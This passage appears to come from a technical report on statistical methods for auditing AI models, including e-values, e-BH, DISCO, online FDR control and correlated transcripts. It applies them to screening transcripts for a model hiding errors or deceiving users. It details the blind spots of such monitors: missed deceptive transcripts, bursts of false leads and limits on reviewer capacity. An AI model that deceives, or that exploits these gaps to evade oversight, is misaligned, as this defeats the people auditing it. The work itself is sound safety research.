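An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The auditor can get an e-value by betting. It starts with $1 and, before each run, bets against the null at odds that would be fair if the null were true. The e-value is the money it has at the end.

Suppose the null is that the model hides errors in at most 10% of runs with a deadline, and the auditor suspects that the true rate is about 30%. A suitable bet multiplies the auditor's money by 0.3/0.1 = 3 when the model hides an error and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 when it doesn't. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

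0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1

so the auditor gains nothing on average, and at lower rates the auditor loses. If the model hides errors in 6 of 20 new runs, the auditor ends up with 3⁶ × 0.78¹⁴, or about $21.60. If it hides errors in only 2, the auditor has about 10 cents left.

When the null is true, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject a single null at the 5% level. Ville's inequality extends this bound to a whole series of bets, so the probability that the total *ever* reaches 1/*a* is also at most *a*. The auditor can check the total after every run and stop as soon as it reaches $20, and the risk of a false result is still no more than 5%.

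This freedom somewhat reduces statistical power. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, and for 6 errors in 20 runs it is 0.046, while the ordinary test gives 0.011.

E-values from successive batches can be multiplied together, just as a gambler can bet the winnings from one race on the next. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) gives the condition that each new e-value must average at most 1 given everything that happened before it. The auditor can therefore look at the first batch before deciding whether to run a second, how large to make it and which prompts to use. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary tests, where an honest account of a search must include what the researcher would have done if the first test had come out differently. With betting, the researcher only has to place each bet before seeing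 its result and risk only the money left from the previous bet.

Multiplying two e-values from the same transcripts is usually wrong, because it counts the same evidence twice. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) notes that averaging them is always valid.

The auditor should also avoid bets that can lose everything. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that one e-value of zero makes the product zero for good, however strong the later evidence is. They recommend the bet that maximises the average logarithm of the e-value, because it makes the money grow fastest in the long run. If the model does hide errors in 30% of runs, the money in the bet above grows by about 17% per run and typically takes about 30 runs to reach $100.

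Zhou and colleagues use betting to test a single null hypothesis, that the model meets a minimum standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The auditor can choose a new group to bet on after every answer. In some experiments, 20 answers were enough to reach a conclusion. Rejecting the null shows that the model fails on at least one such group, but may not show which. An auditor who wants a list of specific patterns has to test many nulls.

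### Converting p-values

Many standard tests produce p-values, which the auditor can convert with a function called a calibrator. Madras and colleagues use

*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1)

where the auditor chooses κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it is under an exact null, the average of *e* is exactly 1. Smaller values of κ make bolder bets. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(2√*p*):

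| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 50 |

A batch with a p-value above 0.25 therefore has an e-value below 1, which lowers the running product. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 have e-values of 5 each, which multiply to 125. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) shows that e-values converted from successive batches' p-values can be multiplied if each p-value is valid given everything before it.

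### The e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure, proposed by Wang and Ramdas, is a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With *m* hypotheses and a target FDR of *q*, it works as follows:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the highest rank *k* at which the e-value is at least *m*/(*qk*).
3. Select the hypotheses with the *k* largest e-values. If no e-value is large enough for its rank, select nothing.

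Ren and Barber's method for combining knockoff runs uses the same rule.

The proof is shorter than the one for BH. Suppose the procedure selects *R* hypotheses, including a true null with e-value *e*. That true null adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion. Since *e* is at least *m*/(*qR*), 1/*R* is at most *qe*/*m*. The average of *e* is at most 1, so each true null adds at most *q*/*m* to the FDR, and together they add at most *q*.

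This argument does not require the e-values to be independent. That is useful for an automated auditor, because its hypotheses often overlap. If it tests "when the user mentions a deadline" and "when the user sounds rushed" on some of the same transcripts, the two results will be related in a way that is hard to describe.

The procedure tolerates two other common problems. Wang and Ramdas show that the agent can drop hypotheses after seeing their results, as long as *m* still counts every hypothesis it tested. They also show that small errors in the e-values change the FDR limit proportionately. If a faulty judge made the e-values of true nulls average 1.2 instead of 1, the limit would rise from 10% to 12%.

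### What e-BH costs in power

Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses at an FDR of 0.1. To select ten of them, BH requires each of the ten p-values to be at most 10 × 0.1/100 = 0.01, while e-BH requires each of the ten e-values to be at least 100/(0.1 × 10) = 100. The calibrator 1/(2√*p*) gives an e-value that large only when *p* is 0.000025 or less.

| Procedure | Largest p-value allowed for ten selections | Valid under any dependence? |
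|---|---|---|
| BH | 0.01 | No |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.0019 | Yes |
| e-BH, *e* = 1/√*p* − 1 | 0.000098 | Yes |
| e-BH, *e* = 1/(2√*p*) | 0.000025 | Yes |

The e-BH cut-off in the last row is 400 times stricter than BH's. Only part of this comes from validity under any dependence, which Benjamini–Yekutieli achieves by dividing the BH level by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 5.2. The remaining factor of about 77 comes from the calibrator, which has to give useful e-values across a wide range of p-values.

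An auditor who knew in advance that about ten hypotheses would pass could use a calibrator that assigns an e-value of 100 when *p* is at most 0.01 and zero otherwise. E-BH would then accept the same p-values as BH in this example, under any dependence. But if only nine hypotheses passed, e-BH would select none, and the other 91 would stay at zero in all later batches.

Converting a single p-value is therefore a poor reason to use e-BH, but the case for it is stronger when evidence arrives in batches. The three batches whose e-values multiplied to 125 would be enough for a list of ten, though none would be close to enough alone. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it misses real effects it could have found.

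### How often automated auditors report false patterns

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this on five tasks. In one, an agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for topics on which a model answers without hedging words. The other three examined which colours of cat image models draw, whether they draw people as right-handed, and how well they complete mirror-image patterns. None of the tasks involved deception. Patterns of deception are probably rarer than patterns in recipe length and would be harder to score.

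The researchers ran the recipe task with three models as the searching agent, which gave seven settings in all. They compared five existing methods, each with a budget of 400 to 900 queries. The simplest is self-report, in which the target model describes its own behaviour. The most adaptive follows Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent, which logs every answer and uses the log to choose more queries and write its hypotheses.

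There was no list of true patterns to compare the results with, so Madras and colleagues tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They counted a pattern as verified if the new p-value was 0.05 or less. For their main estimate of the FDR, they used Storey's method, which doubles the share of new p-values above 0.5. These are the average estimates, before and after they added e-BH with a target of 10%:

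| Method | Text tasks | Text, with e-BH | Image tasks | Image, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

Madras and colleagues give the range of uncorrected false discovery rates as 40% to 95% in one place and 40% to 100% in another, but in their detailed results, individual settings range from 8% to 100%. The unweighted average across the seven settings is 38% for the investigator agent and 82% for self-report.

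In one failed example, GPT-image-2 reported that it would complete fewer than 90% of patterns correctly when they were dense or had dark backgrounds. On new queries, it completed 99 out of 100 correctly.

The check with 100 queries can reject real patterns, which makes the false discovery rate (FDR) look too high. If the null is that a behaviour occurs at most 20% of the time, a pattern is verified only if the behaviour occurs in at least 28 of the 100 answers. A pattern with a true rate of 25% is real but has only about a 28% chance of passing. Storey's method can also overestimate the FDR, because a claim that is the opposite of the truth tends to have a new p-value near 1 and so counts double. For self-report on the handedness task, Storey's method gives an FDR of 72%, while counting the patterns that failed verification gives 49%.

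Some errors could also go unnoticed because the same agent wrote the queries for the search and the check. A pattern that depends on how the agent phrases questions could pass both. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in another way.

### Adding e-BH to existing methods

To add e-BH, Madras and colleagues had each method search for hypotheses with half of its query budget. They used the other half to test those hypotheses on new queries, then converted the p-values to e-values and ran e-BH. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Part of this loss must come from searching with half as many queries rather than from the stricter threshold.

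The corrected methods still exceeded the 10% target on some image tasks. On the handedness task, the estimated FDR was 29% for self-report, 21% for adaptive red teaming and 20% for repeated-sample probing, and all three 95% confidence intervals were above 10%. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods sometimes proposed hypotheses that weren't valid or testable. The e-BH guarantee applies only to the null that the agent tested. If the agent tests one claim and reports a vaguer or broader one, the reported claim can be false even when the statistics are correct.

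### DISCO

E-BH also requires the auditor to fix *m*, or an upper limit on it, before the search. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an agent could test up to 30 hypotheses, so *m* has to be 30. Selecting five hypotheses at an FDR of 0.1 then requires each to have an e-value of at least 60. If the agent spends several batches on each hypothesis and tests only 12, the threshold is still 60, although it would be 24 if *m* could be set to 12.

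Setting *m* to the number of hypotheses actually tested isn't safe, because the agent may have stopped at a lucky moment. Suppose no pattern exists, and the e-value for the *k*th hypothesis is 10*k* with probability 1/(10*k*) and 0 otherwise. Each e-value is valid because its expected value is 1. If the agent stops at the first nonzero e-value, e-BH with *m* = *k* selects that hypothesis, because its threshold is exactly 10*k*. With up to 30 hypotheses, about a third of audits would end this way, each with one false lead as its only finding.

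Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, makes it possible to use the actual number. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses a hypothesis, either a new one or one it has already tested.
2. It sends a batch of new queries to the target model.
3. It tests the answers and gets a p-value.
4. It converts the p-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.

When the query budget runs out, e-BH selects from all the hypotheses tested. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

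- **Freezing.** The agent stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has had a set number of batches. In the main experiments, these limits were 50 and three.
- **Restricted information.** When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only which broad range each e-value is in. It doesn't see the exact e-value or the target model's answers.
- **Known p-values.** The auditor knows how the p-values are distributed when the null is true, which allows simulation of the e-values.
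- **No memory.** The target model's answer depends only on the current query and not on earlier ones.

The restriction on information prevents the agent from stopping because an e-value is unusually high within its range. The number of hypotheses tested therefore reveals nothing more about an e-value once its history of ranges is known. In the version with two ranges, below the ceiling and at or above it, this leads to the limit

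FDR ≤ *qA* + *MH*

where *A* is the average final e-value of a true null that stays below the ceiling, *M* is the largest possible number of hypotheses, and *H* is the chance that a true null reaches the ceiling. For *q* = 0.05, *M* = 30, κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, simulation gives an *A* of about 1 and an *H* of 0.00006, so the limit is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, *A* is 0.75 but *H* is 0.0026, and the limit rises to about 12%. The auditor can compensate by running e-BH at a stricter level.

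For the main experiments, Madras and colleagues used a less conservative limit, calculated after each run. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% as long as no true null has reached the ceiling. They put the chance of a true null reaching the ceiling at no more than about 4% on average for text tasks and 2% for image tasks. Including those cases, the overall limit on the FDR is about 12% to 14%.

The table compares DISCO with a version that fixes *m* in advance and with a simpler rule that reports any pattern whose e-value reaches 10. Each figure is the average number of verified patterns per run.

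| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Fixed number of hypotheses | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Report any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more verified patterns than the fixed-number version, with an estimated FDR of 1% or less for both. The gain varied by task and was almost zero on the mirror-image task (1.05 patterns against 1.00). Hiding the answers from the agent didn't seem to hurt performance. On text tasks, the restricted version of DISCO found 8.9 verified patterns, while a version that saw exact e-values and answers found 5.3. However, the version that saw them also had to use a different FDR limit.

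The simple rule in the last row did about as well as DISCO, although it doesn't control the FDR. It would probably do worse in a search for deception. If an agent tested 100 hypotheses and only one was true, each of the other 99 could have up to a 10% chance of reaching an e-value of 10, which could mean nearly ten false leads for one real one. In a simulation by Madras and colleagues where real patterns were rare, the simple rule exceeded its target FDR, while DISCO and the fixed-number version stayed within theirs.

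### Screens that never end

A company that monitors its models continuously has no final list of hypotheses on which to run BH or e-BH. New hypotheses arrive with every release, and the company has to decide on each one before seeing the next. Online FDR methods handle this with an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it, because a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding the same FDR limit.

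*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced one such method, LORD. In a later version, LORD++, the auditor chooses a starting budget *w* of at most *q* and a sequence of positive numbers γ₁, γ₂, ... that add up to 1. Before any discovery, the p-value cut-off for test *t* is *w*γₜ. The first discovery adds *q* − *w* to the budget, and each later one adds *q*. The auditor spreads each addition over the following tests using the same sequence.

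Suppose *q* is 0.1, *w* is 0.05, and the sequence falls in proportion to 1/*t*². The cut-off is 0.03 for the first test and 0.0003 for the tenth. If the tenth test produces the first discovery, the cut-off for the eleventh returns to about 0.03. If the eleventh also produces a discovery, the cut-off for the twelfth rises to about 0.07.

The sum of all the cut-offs used so far is an estimate of the number of false leads, and LORD++ keeps this sum at or below *q* times the number of discoveries (or *q* if there are none). BH uses the same estimate.

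LORD is a poor choice for testing individual transcripts when deception is rare. If the first deceptive transcript were number 10,000, the cut-off in this example would have fallen to about 0.0000000003 by then. Spreading the starting budget evenly over the first 10,000 tests would give a cut-off of 0.000005, or a score of about 4.4, but would leave nothing for later tests unless one of the first 10,000 produced a discovery. Online methods are better suited to a stream of hypotheses about behaviour, particularly if the auditor tests the most plausible ones first.

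*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method that uses up the budget more slowly. The auditor picks a point λ, such as 0.5, and a test uses none of the budget if its p-value is λ or less. Tests with larger p-values use more to compensate. Like Storey's method, SAFFRON uses the large p-values to estimate how many nulls are true. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON can make more discoveries than LORD++ when a substantial fraction of the nulls are false and the signals are strong.

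LORD and SAFFRON control a modified FDR, which is close to the marginal FDR (the expected number of false leads divided by the expected number of leads), if each p-value is valid given the earlier results. The original proofs for the ordinary FDR also required independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to p-values with positive, local dependence, as might occur when an auditor tests several similar hypotheses in a row. An agent that reuses old transcripts to test a hypothesis it drew from them doesn't meet even the condition for controlling the modified FDR, because the p-value is no longer valid given what the agent has already seen.

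## Dependence between transcripts, prompts and features

If innocent transcripts' scores are independent, as assumed in the million-transcript calculations, nearly every screen at a BH level of 0.1 produces three or four false leads. In practice, whatever makes one innocent transcript look suspicious often affects many others, so false leads tend to occur in groups.

### Where dependence comes from

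An auditor who runs one prompt 20 times gets 20 transcripts with the same topic and instructions. If something in the wording sets off the detector, most of the 20 will score highly. Templates create the same dependence on a larger scale, as when a shop sends a model thousands of requests that differ only in the customer's name and order number. Each turn in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, so a misunderstanding at the third turn can raise the score of every later turn.

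Transcripts can also be dependent because the same judge scored them. A judge that mistakes sarcasm for lying, as Gupta and colleagues' probes did, will flag sarcastic transcripts from many unrelated users. Inside the model, features for refunds and apologies may fire together, so if one is associated with deception by chance, the other probably will be too. Conformal p-values are dependent when an auditor calculates them all from one reference set, because a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts all of them.

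### Positive dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the FDR under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). A set of possible p-value lists is "increasing" if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. PRDS holds if, for every innocent item (a true null) and every increasing set, the probability that the p-values fall in the set, given that item's p-value, never goes down as that p-value goes up. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes the condition more simply as requiring that a small p-value for a true null not make small p-values elsewhere less likely.

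An innocent item on a list of *R* leads adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion. Under positive dependence, the list tends to be longer when an innocent item has a small p-value, so the item adds less. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that this tends to make BH conservative.

If the scores are normally distributed and only high ones count as suspicious, PRDS holds when no innocent item has a negative correlation with any other item. The deceptive items can be correlated with each other in any way. Benjamini and Yekutieli's examples include comparing several treatments with one control group. Comparing 30 versions of a prompt with one baseline creates the same kind of dependence, because an unusually low baseline rate makes all 30 versions look worse.

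The proof doesn't cover every common design. Two-sided tests need stronger assumptions. Comparing every pair of models violates PRDS, although Benjamini and Yekutieli cite simulations in which BH still controlled the FDR. A judge that ranks transcripts against each other, instead of scoring each separately, creates negative dependence because one transcript can move up only if another moves down.

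### One reference set for every p-value

Bates and colleagues proved that the conformal p-values satisfy PRDS, which means BH works with a shared reference set. To see why the p-values satisfy PRDS, we can pool the score of one innocent test transcript with the *n* reference scores. The transcript is equally likely to have any rank in this pool, whatever the other test transcripts score. For a given pool, a lower rank gives the transcript a larger p-value and leaves higher scores in the reference set. Every other test transcript then has at least as many reference scores above it, so its p-value either stays the same or rises.

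The theorem assumes that no scores are tied, though a modified p-value allows for ties. It also requires innocent test transcripts to be independent of each other, of the reference set and of the data used to train the detector. It therefore covers the dependence that the reference set creates, but not dependence from templates or repeated prompts. Templates also make the reference set less informative. If 300,000 reference transcripts came from 1,500 templates, and transcripts from the same template scored almost the same, the auditor would learn little more from them than from 1,500 independent transcripts.

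The correlation between any two innocent p-values (or any function of them) is only 1/(*n* + 2), but it can still invalidate methods that add up evidence from many transcripts, such as Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a whole batch is innocent. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the reference set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20.5%. For still larger batches, the rate approaches 50%.

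### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

For other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the auditor can run BH at a stricter level:

*q* / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*m*)

This controls the FDR at *q* however the p-values are related. For a million tests, the sum is about 14.4, so a target of 0.1 becomes 0.007. For the ten p-values worked by hand earlier, the sum is 2.93 and the target becomes 0.034. The third p-value, 0.012, now exceeds its threshold of 0.0102, and the later ones exceed theirs, so the correction selects two transcripts instead of five.

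In the million-transcript screen, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction reduces the number of deceptive transcripts found from about 31 to 10. Bonferroni at 0.1, which is also valid under any dependence, would find about 12. In this screen, the Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off is looser than Bonferroni's only when the list has at least 15 leads. With ten million transcripts, 1,000 of them deceptive, Benjamini–Yekutieli would find nearly 100 and Bonferroni just over 50.

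The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction guards against an extreme form of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss the corresponding worst case for the family-wise error rate, and they call the distribution that reaches it "quite bizarre" and say it rarely occurs in practice. E-BH also controls the false discovery rate under any dependence.

### Clean screens and disastrous ones

Even when BH controls the FDR, dependence can make some screens much worse than the average. Suppose the innocent transcripts among the million come from 5,000 templates, about 200 from each, and the detector gives the same score to every innocent transcript from a given template. The 100 deceptive transcripts have independent scores, as before.

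In most screens, no template scores high enough to be selected, and BH at 0.1 finds about 30 deceptive transcripts with no false leads. But if one template scores above about 4.06, all 200 of its transcripts are selected together. Adding that many transcripts lowers the BH cut-off from about 4.5 to 4.06, which adds about 17 more deceptive transcripts. The list then has about 248 leads, of which 81% are false.

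| | Independent transcripts | 5,000 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Screens with no false leads | 3% | 88% |
| Usual number of false leads in the other screens | 3 or 4 | 200 |
| FDR | 10% | 10% |

The FDR is the same in both columns, but with templates, an auditor who assumed about 10% of the leads were false would be wrong in almost every screen. The 10% is also an average over the templates that might have appeared in the traffic. If the same troublesome template appeared every month, the auditor would get 200 false leads each time.

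In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) tested the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on biological data. They simulated datasets and shuffled the labels of real ones, about 610,000 in all, so that every null hypothesis was true. When features were correlated, BH at 5% selected nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, as it should, but in some of the others it selected as many as 20% of all features. In data on about 65 chemicals measured in urine, it sometimes selected around 85% of them.

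They warn against inferring from a large number of discoveries that some must be real. A non-empty BH list is still evidence that the model deceived someone, but 200 discoveries from one template are hardly stronger evidence than one.

Kanduri and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction as a compromise, because in their tests it made these bursts rarer and smaller and lost less power than Bonferroni. In the template example, the correction would reduce the share of screens with a burst from about 12% to 1%, but each burst would still contain at least 200 false leads.

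They also suggest checking a long list by testing whether the selected items are strongly correlated with each other, and by repeating the analysis on data with no real effects to count how often it produces a list that long. An auditor could run the second check on batches of innocent transcripts, as long as the batches contained whole templates. Sampling transcripts one by one from a much larger pool would break up the groups that cause the bursts.

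### Wider and narrower nulls

Correlation can also make the histogram of innocent scores considerably wider or narrower than the theoretical null, even if that null is correct for each item on its own (Efron, 2007, *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*).

In the simplest case, the scores of every pair of innocent transcripts have a correlation of 0.3. Each score is √0.3 times a factor common to the whole screen, plus √0.7 times the transcript's own random part. The common factor might reflect how harsh this month's version of the judge is. Over many screens, each transcript's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Within one screen, the common factor is the same for all transcripts, so the histogram of scores has a standard deviation of only √0.7, or about 0.84, and its centre shifts from screen to screen. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale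 inference* (2024) describes this effect using a shifted normal curve with variance 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

| Common factor | Centre of innocent scores | Innocent transcripts above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 320 |

The average over all screens is still 3.4. The common factor is 2 or more in about 2% of screens, and those screens account for most of the false leads. An empirical null would help, because an auditor could see that the histogram's centre had moved to 1.10 and adjust the p-values.

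The histogram can become wider when there are several groups. Efron estimated that the genes in his breast-cancer data were as correlated as if they formed ten independent groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each. If the million transcripts formed ten such groups of equal size, each group's scores would have a width of 0.71 around the group's own centre. The combined histogram would be wider the farther apart the ten centres happened to lie, and its width would be between about 0.82 and 1.16 in 90% of screens. This amount of correlation would almost never produce the breast-cancer histogram's width of 1.58, which probably had other causes too.

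Correlated scores can widen a histogram without putting more innocent transcripts at the extremes. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) gives an example of correlated null scores that look like a normal curve of width 1.6 in the middle but have much shorter tails than that curve. For the ten groups, a normal curve of width 1.16 predicts about 52 innocent transcripts above 4.5, but even a group with a common factor of 2 would contribute fewer than one. An auditor who fitted a normal empirical null to this histogram would set the cut-off too high and miss deceptive transcripts.

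### How much repeated runs are worth

Suppose an auditor runs each prompt *k* times, and any two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the prompt's average score is then larger than it would be with *k* independent runs by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the runs provide about as much information as three independent ones (20/6.7). Adding more runs would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent runs (1/0.3).

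Earlier, an auditor compared misreporting rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, with 20,000 runs under each condition, and got a standard error of 0.148 percentage points and a *z* of 3.4. If each condition had used its own 1,000 prompts, with 20 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt, the standard error would be √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times larger, or 0.38 points. The *z* would then be 1.3 and the p-value 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to the choice of prompts.

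The design effect matters when the auditor wants to generalize to other prompts. If the auditor only wants to know how often a model lies in response to one prompt, separate runs of that prompt are independent, so 20 runs count as 20 samples. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. An auditor can estimate the real figure from a pilot study by comparing how much scores vary between prompts with how much they vary between runs of the same prompt.

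### Testing clusters instead of transcripts

A cluster is a group of related items, such as the transcripts from one template or the turns of one conversation. The auditor can calculate one p-value for each cluster and run BH on these p-values. The FDR then refers to the share of selected clusters that are innocent.

How to combine the p-values within a cluster depends on how deception would show up. If the auditor is looking for one bad transcript among many, they can multiply the smallest p-value in the cluster by the number of transcripts in it. This is a Bonferroni correction, so it is valid under any dependence within the cluster. In the template example, if each deceptive transcript belongs to a different template, the auditor would still find about 30 of them, because multiplying each p-value by 200 exactly offsets the reduction from a million tests to 5,000. But a template with no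 deceptive transcripts would now count as at most one lead, so its transcripts could no longer loosen the cut-off for each other. The share of screens that select such a template would fall from about 12% to 1.5%.

If a template makes the model slightly deceptive in most runs, it is better to combine all the scores. One way is Stouffer's method, which divides the sum of the *z*-values by the standard deviation of that sum. For 20 independent runs, that standard deviation is √20, or 4.5. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs, it is √(20 × 6.7), or 11.6. An auditor who used 4.5 for the correlated runs in a test at the 5% level would flag about 26% of innocent prompts.

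Bates and colleagues compared several methods in a simulation with batches of ten items. In one batch out of ten, about half the items were outliers. Fisher's test, which combines many moderate signals well, detected nearly all of these batches, but it exceeded the FDR limit for many of the reference sets unless Bates and colleagues used their stricter p-values. Simes' test, which rejects a batch if BH would select anything in it, detected none. Simes' test works best for a few strong signals, but with 1,000 reference items, no conformal p-value could be smaller than about 0.001.

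The auditor has to define the clusters before seeing the scores, or they could choose a grouping that fits the results. Clusters can still depend on each other, for example if the same judge scored them all.

### Resampling whole clusters

The auditor can also estimate uncertainty directly with a cluster bootstrap. To do this for a difference in misreporting rates, the auditor:

1. draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data
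2. includes every run of each prompt drawn
3. recalculates the difference
4. repeats this thousands of times and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

Drawing individual runs instead of whole clusters would treat the runs as independent and give a standard error that is too small. If both conditions use the same prompts, the auditor should keep each prompt's runs from both conditions together. Some prompts produce more misreports under either condition, and this variation partly cancels out in the comparison, so the standard error may be much smaller than with separate prompts. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. With only five templates, it estimates the variation between templates poorly, however many transcripts each one has.

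### Correlated features

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses resampling to test thousands of correlated features at once. The method lists the sparse autoencoder features that fire anywhere in each text, then tests each feature, for instance by comparing how often it fires in two groups of texts. It controls the *k*-FWER, the probability of *k* or more false discoveries across the whole screen.

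To set the cut-off, Carlson calculates how far each text's value for each feature is from that feature's average. He multiplies all the deviations for a text by the same random number, adds up the results for each feature across the texts, and records the *k*th largest total. He repeats this 10,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded totals as the cut-off. Because all the features in a text get the same multiplier, features that fire together in the data also rise and fall together in the simulation, so the auditor doesn't have to assume independence or PRDS.

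Carlson applied this to 1,033 survey answers from people who had seen one of two versions of a tweet, using 12,005 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. With *k* = 1, the method selected two features. Judging by the published test statistics, ordinary Bonferroni would have selected the same two, so modelling the correlations made no difference here. With *k* = 5, the method selected 11 features, with at most about a 5% chance that five or more were false.

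This limits the number of errors in a single screen, so it protects against bursts of false leads better than a limit on the average does. But four false leads out of 11 would still be 36% of the list. BH at 0.1 would have selected at least eight of the same features, although its guarantee might not apply to two-sided tests with this kind of dependence.

Seven of the 11 features have descriptions that mention articles or reading one, and Carlson acknowledges that some of the features look redundant, so they are not 11 separate findings. His method limits false associations, but identifying which features add information beyond the others would require a conditional test such as knockoffs.

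In a second application, Carlson reports 818 discoveries among 3,915 features of answers about the causes of inflation. The null hypothesis for each feature was that it never fires in the population. A single firing disproves that hypothesis, so the large number of discoveries is little evidence of how well the method works.

An auditor could use the same method to compare deceptive and honest transcripts. Carlson assumes the texts are independent, so the cut-off would be too low if the transcripts included repeated runs of the same prompt. A natural fix would be to give all transcripts from one prompt the same multiplier. The theory also holds only for small *k* and large samples. Carlson says the theory cannot yet be used to limit the false discovery proportion, which would require *k* to grow with the length of the list.

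## How much human review a given error rate requires

Somebody has to read every lead that a screen selects, so an auditor who chooses an error rate is also choosing how many hours of reading to pay for. If a screen selects *R* leads and a share *F* of them are false, then *R*(1 − *F*) of them are true. Rearranging this gives

leads = true leads / (1 − false share)

and multiplying by the minutes each lead takes gives the total review time. At 10 minutes per lead, reviewers spend 11 minutes for each true lead when 10% of leads are false, 20 minutes when half are, 100 minutes when 90% are, and almost 17 hours when 99% are.

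The table applies this to the million transcripts, 100 of them deceptive. For each cut-off, the last column shows the extra reading, compared with the row above, per additional deceptive transcript found.

| Score cut-off | Leads | False share | Hours of review | Deceptive transcripts found | Review time per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 34 | 10% | 6 | 31 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 82 | 39% | 14 | 50 | 25 minutes |
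| 3.5 | 302 | 77% | 50 | 69 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 | 1,434 | 94% | 239 | 84 | 13 hours |
| 2.33 | 10,094 | 99% | 1,682 | 95 | 130 hours |

The 10 minutes is an assumption, and the review hours grow in proportion to it. It might be more than a short chat needs, but it is far too little for a long agent run. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four security incidents in 2026, the runs involved had each taken about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A reviewer would need a summary to judge such a run in 10 minutes.

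According to Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers read around 50 agent transcripts a week by hand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary of the company's later report, gives the same figure. At that pace, a team would finish the list for a cut-off of 4.5 within a week, the list for 3.5 in six weeks, and the list for 2.33 in almost four years.

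Reviewers spend most of this time on innocent transcripts, so the work hardly shrinks when deception is rarer. Even if the model had deceived nobody, a cut-off of 2.33 would produce 10,000 leads. The true base rate could easily be lower than 1 in 10,000. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. The monitoring may have missed some, but if the rate of deception were one in a million, reviewers using a cut-off of 3.5 would spend about 56 hours for each deceptive transcript they found, instead of 44 minutes.

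### When a 10% false discovery rate is too strict

An FDR of 10% keeps the reading short, but in the million-transcript screen it misses 69 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a catch is worth. Suppose that reading a lead costs *c* and that catching a deceptive transcript is worth *v*. If the lead's local FDR (its chance of being innocent) is *L*, reading it produces a catch with probability 1 − *L*. The lead is therefore worth reading if

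(1 − *L*)*v* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *L* ≤ 1 − *c*/*v*

Only the ratio of *v* to *c* matters, so the auditor can express the value of a catch as a number of reviews. If a catch is worth 100 reviews, any lead with at least a 1% chance of being deceptive is worth reading.

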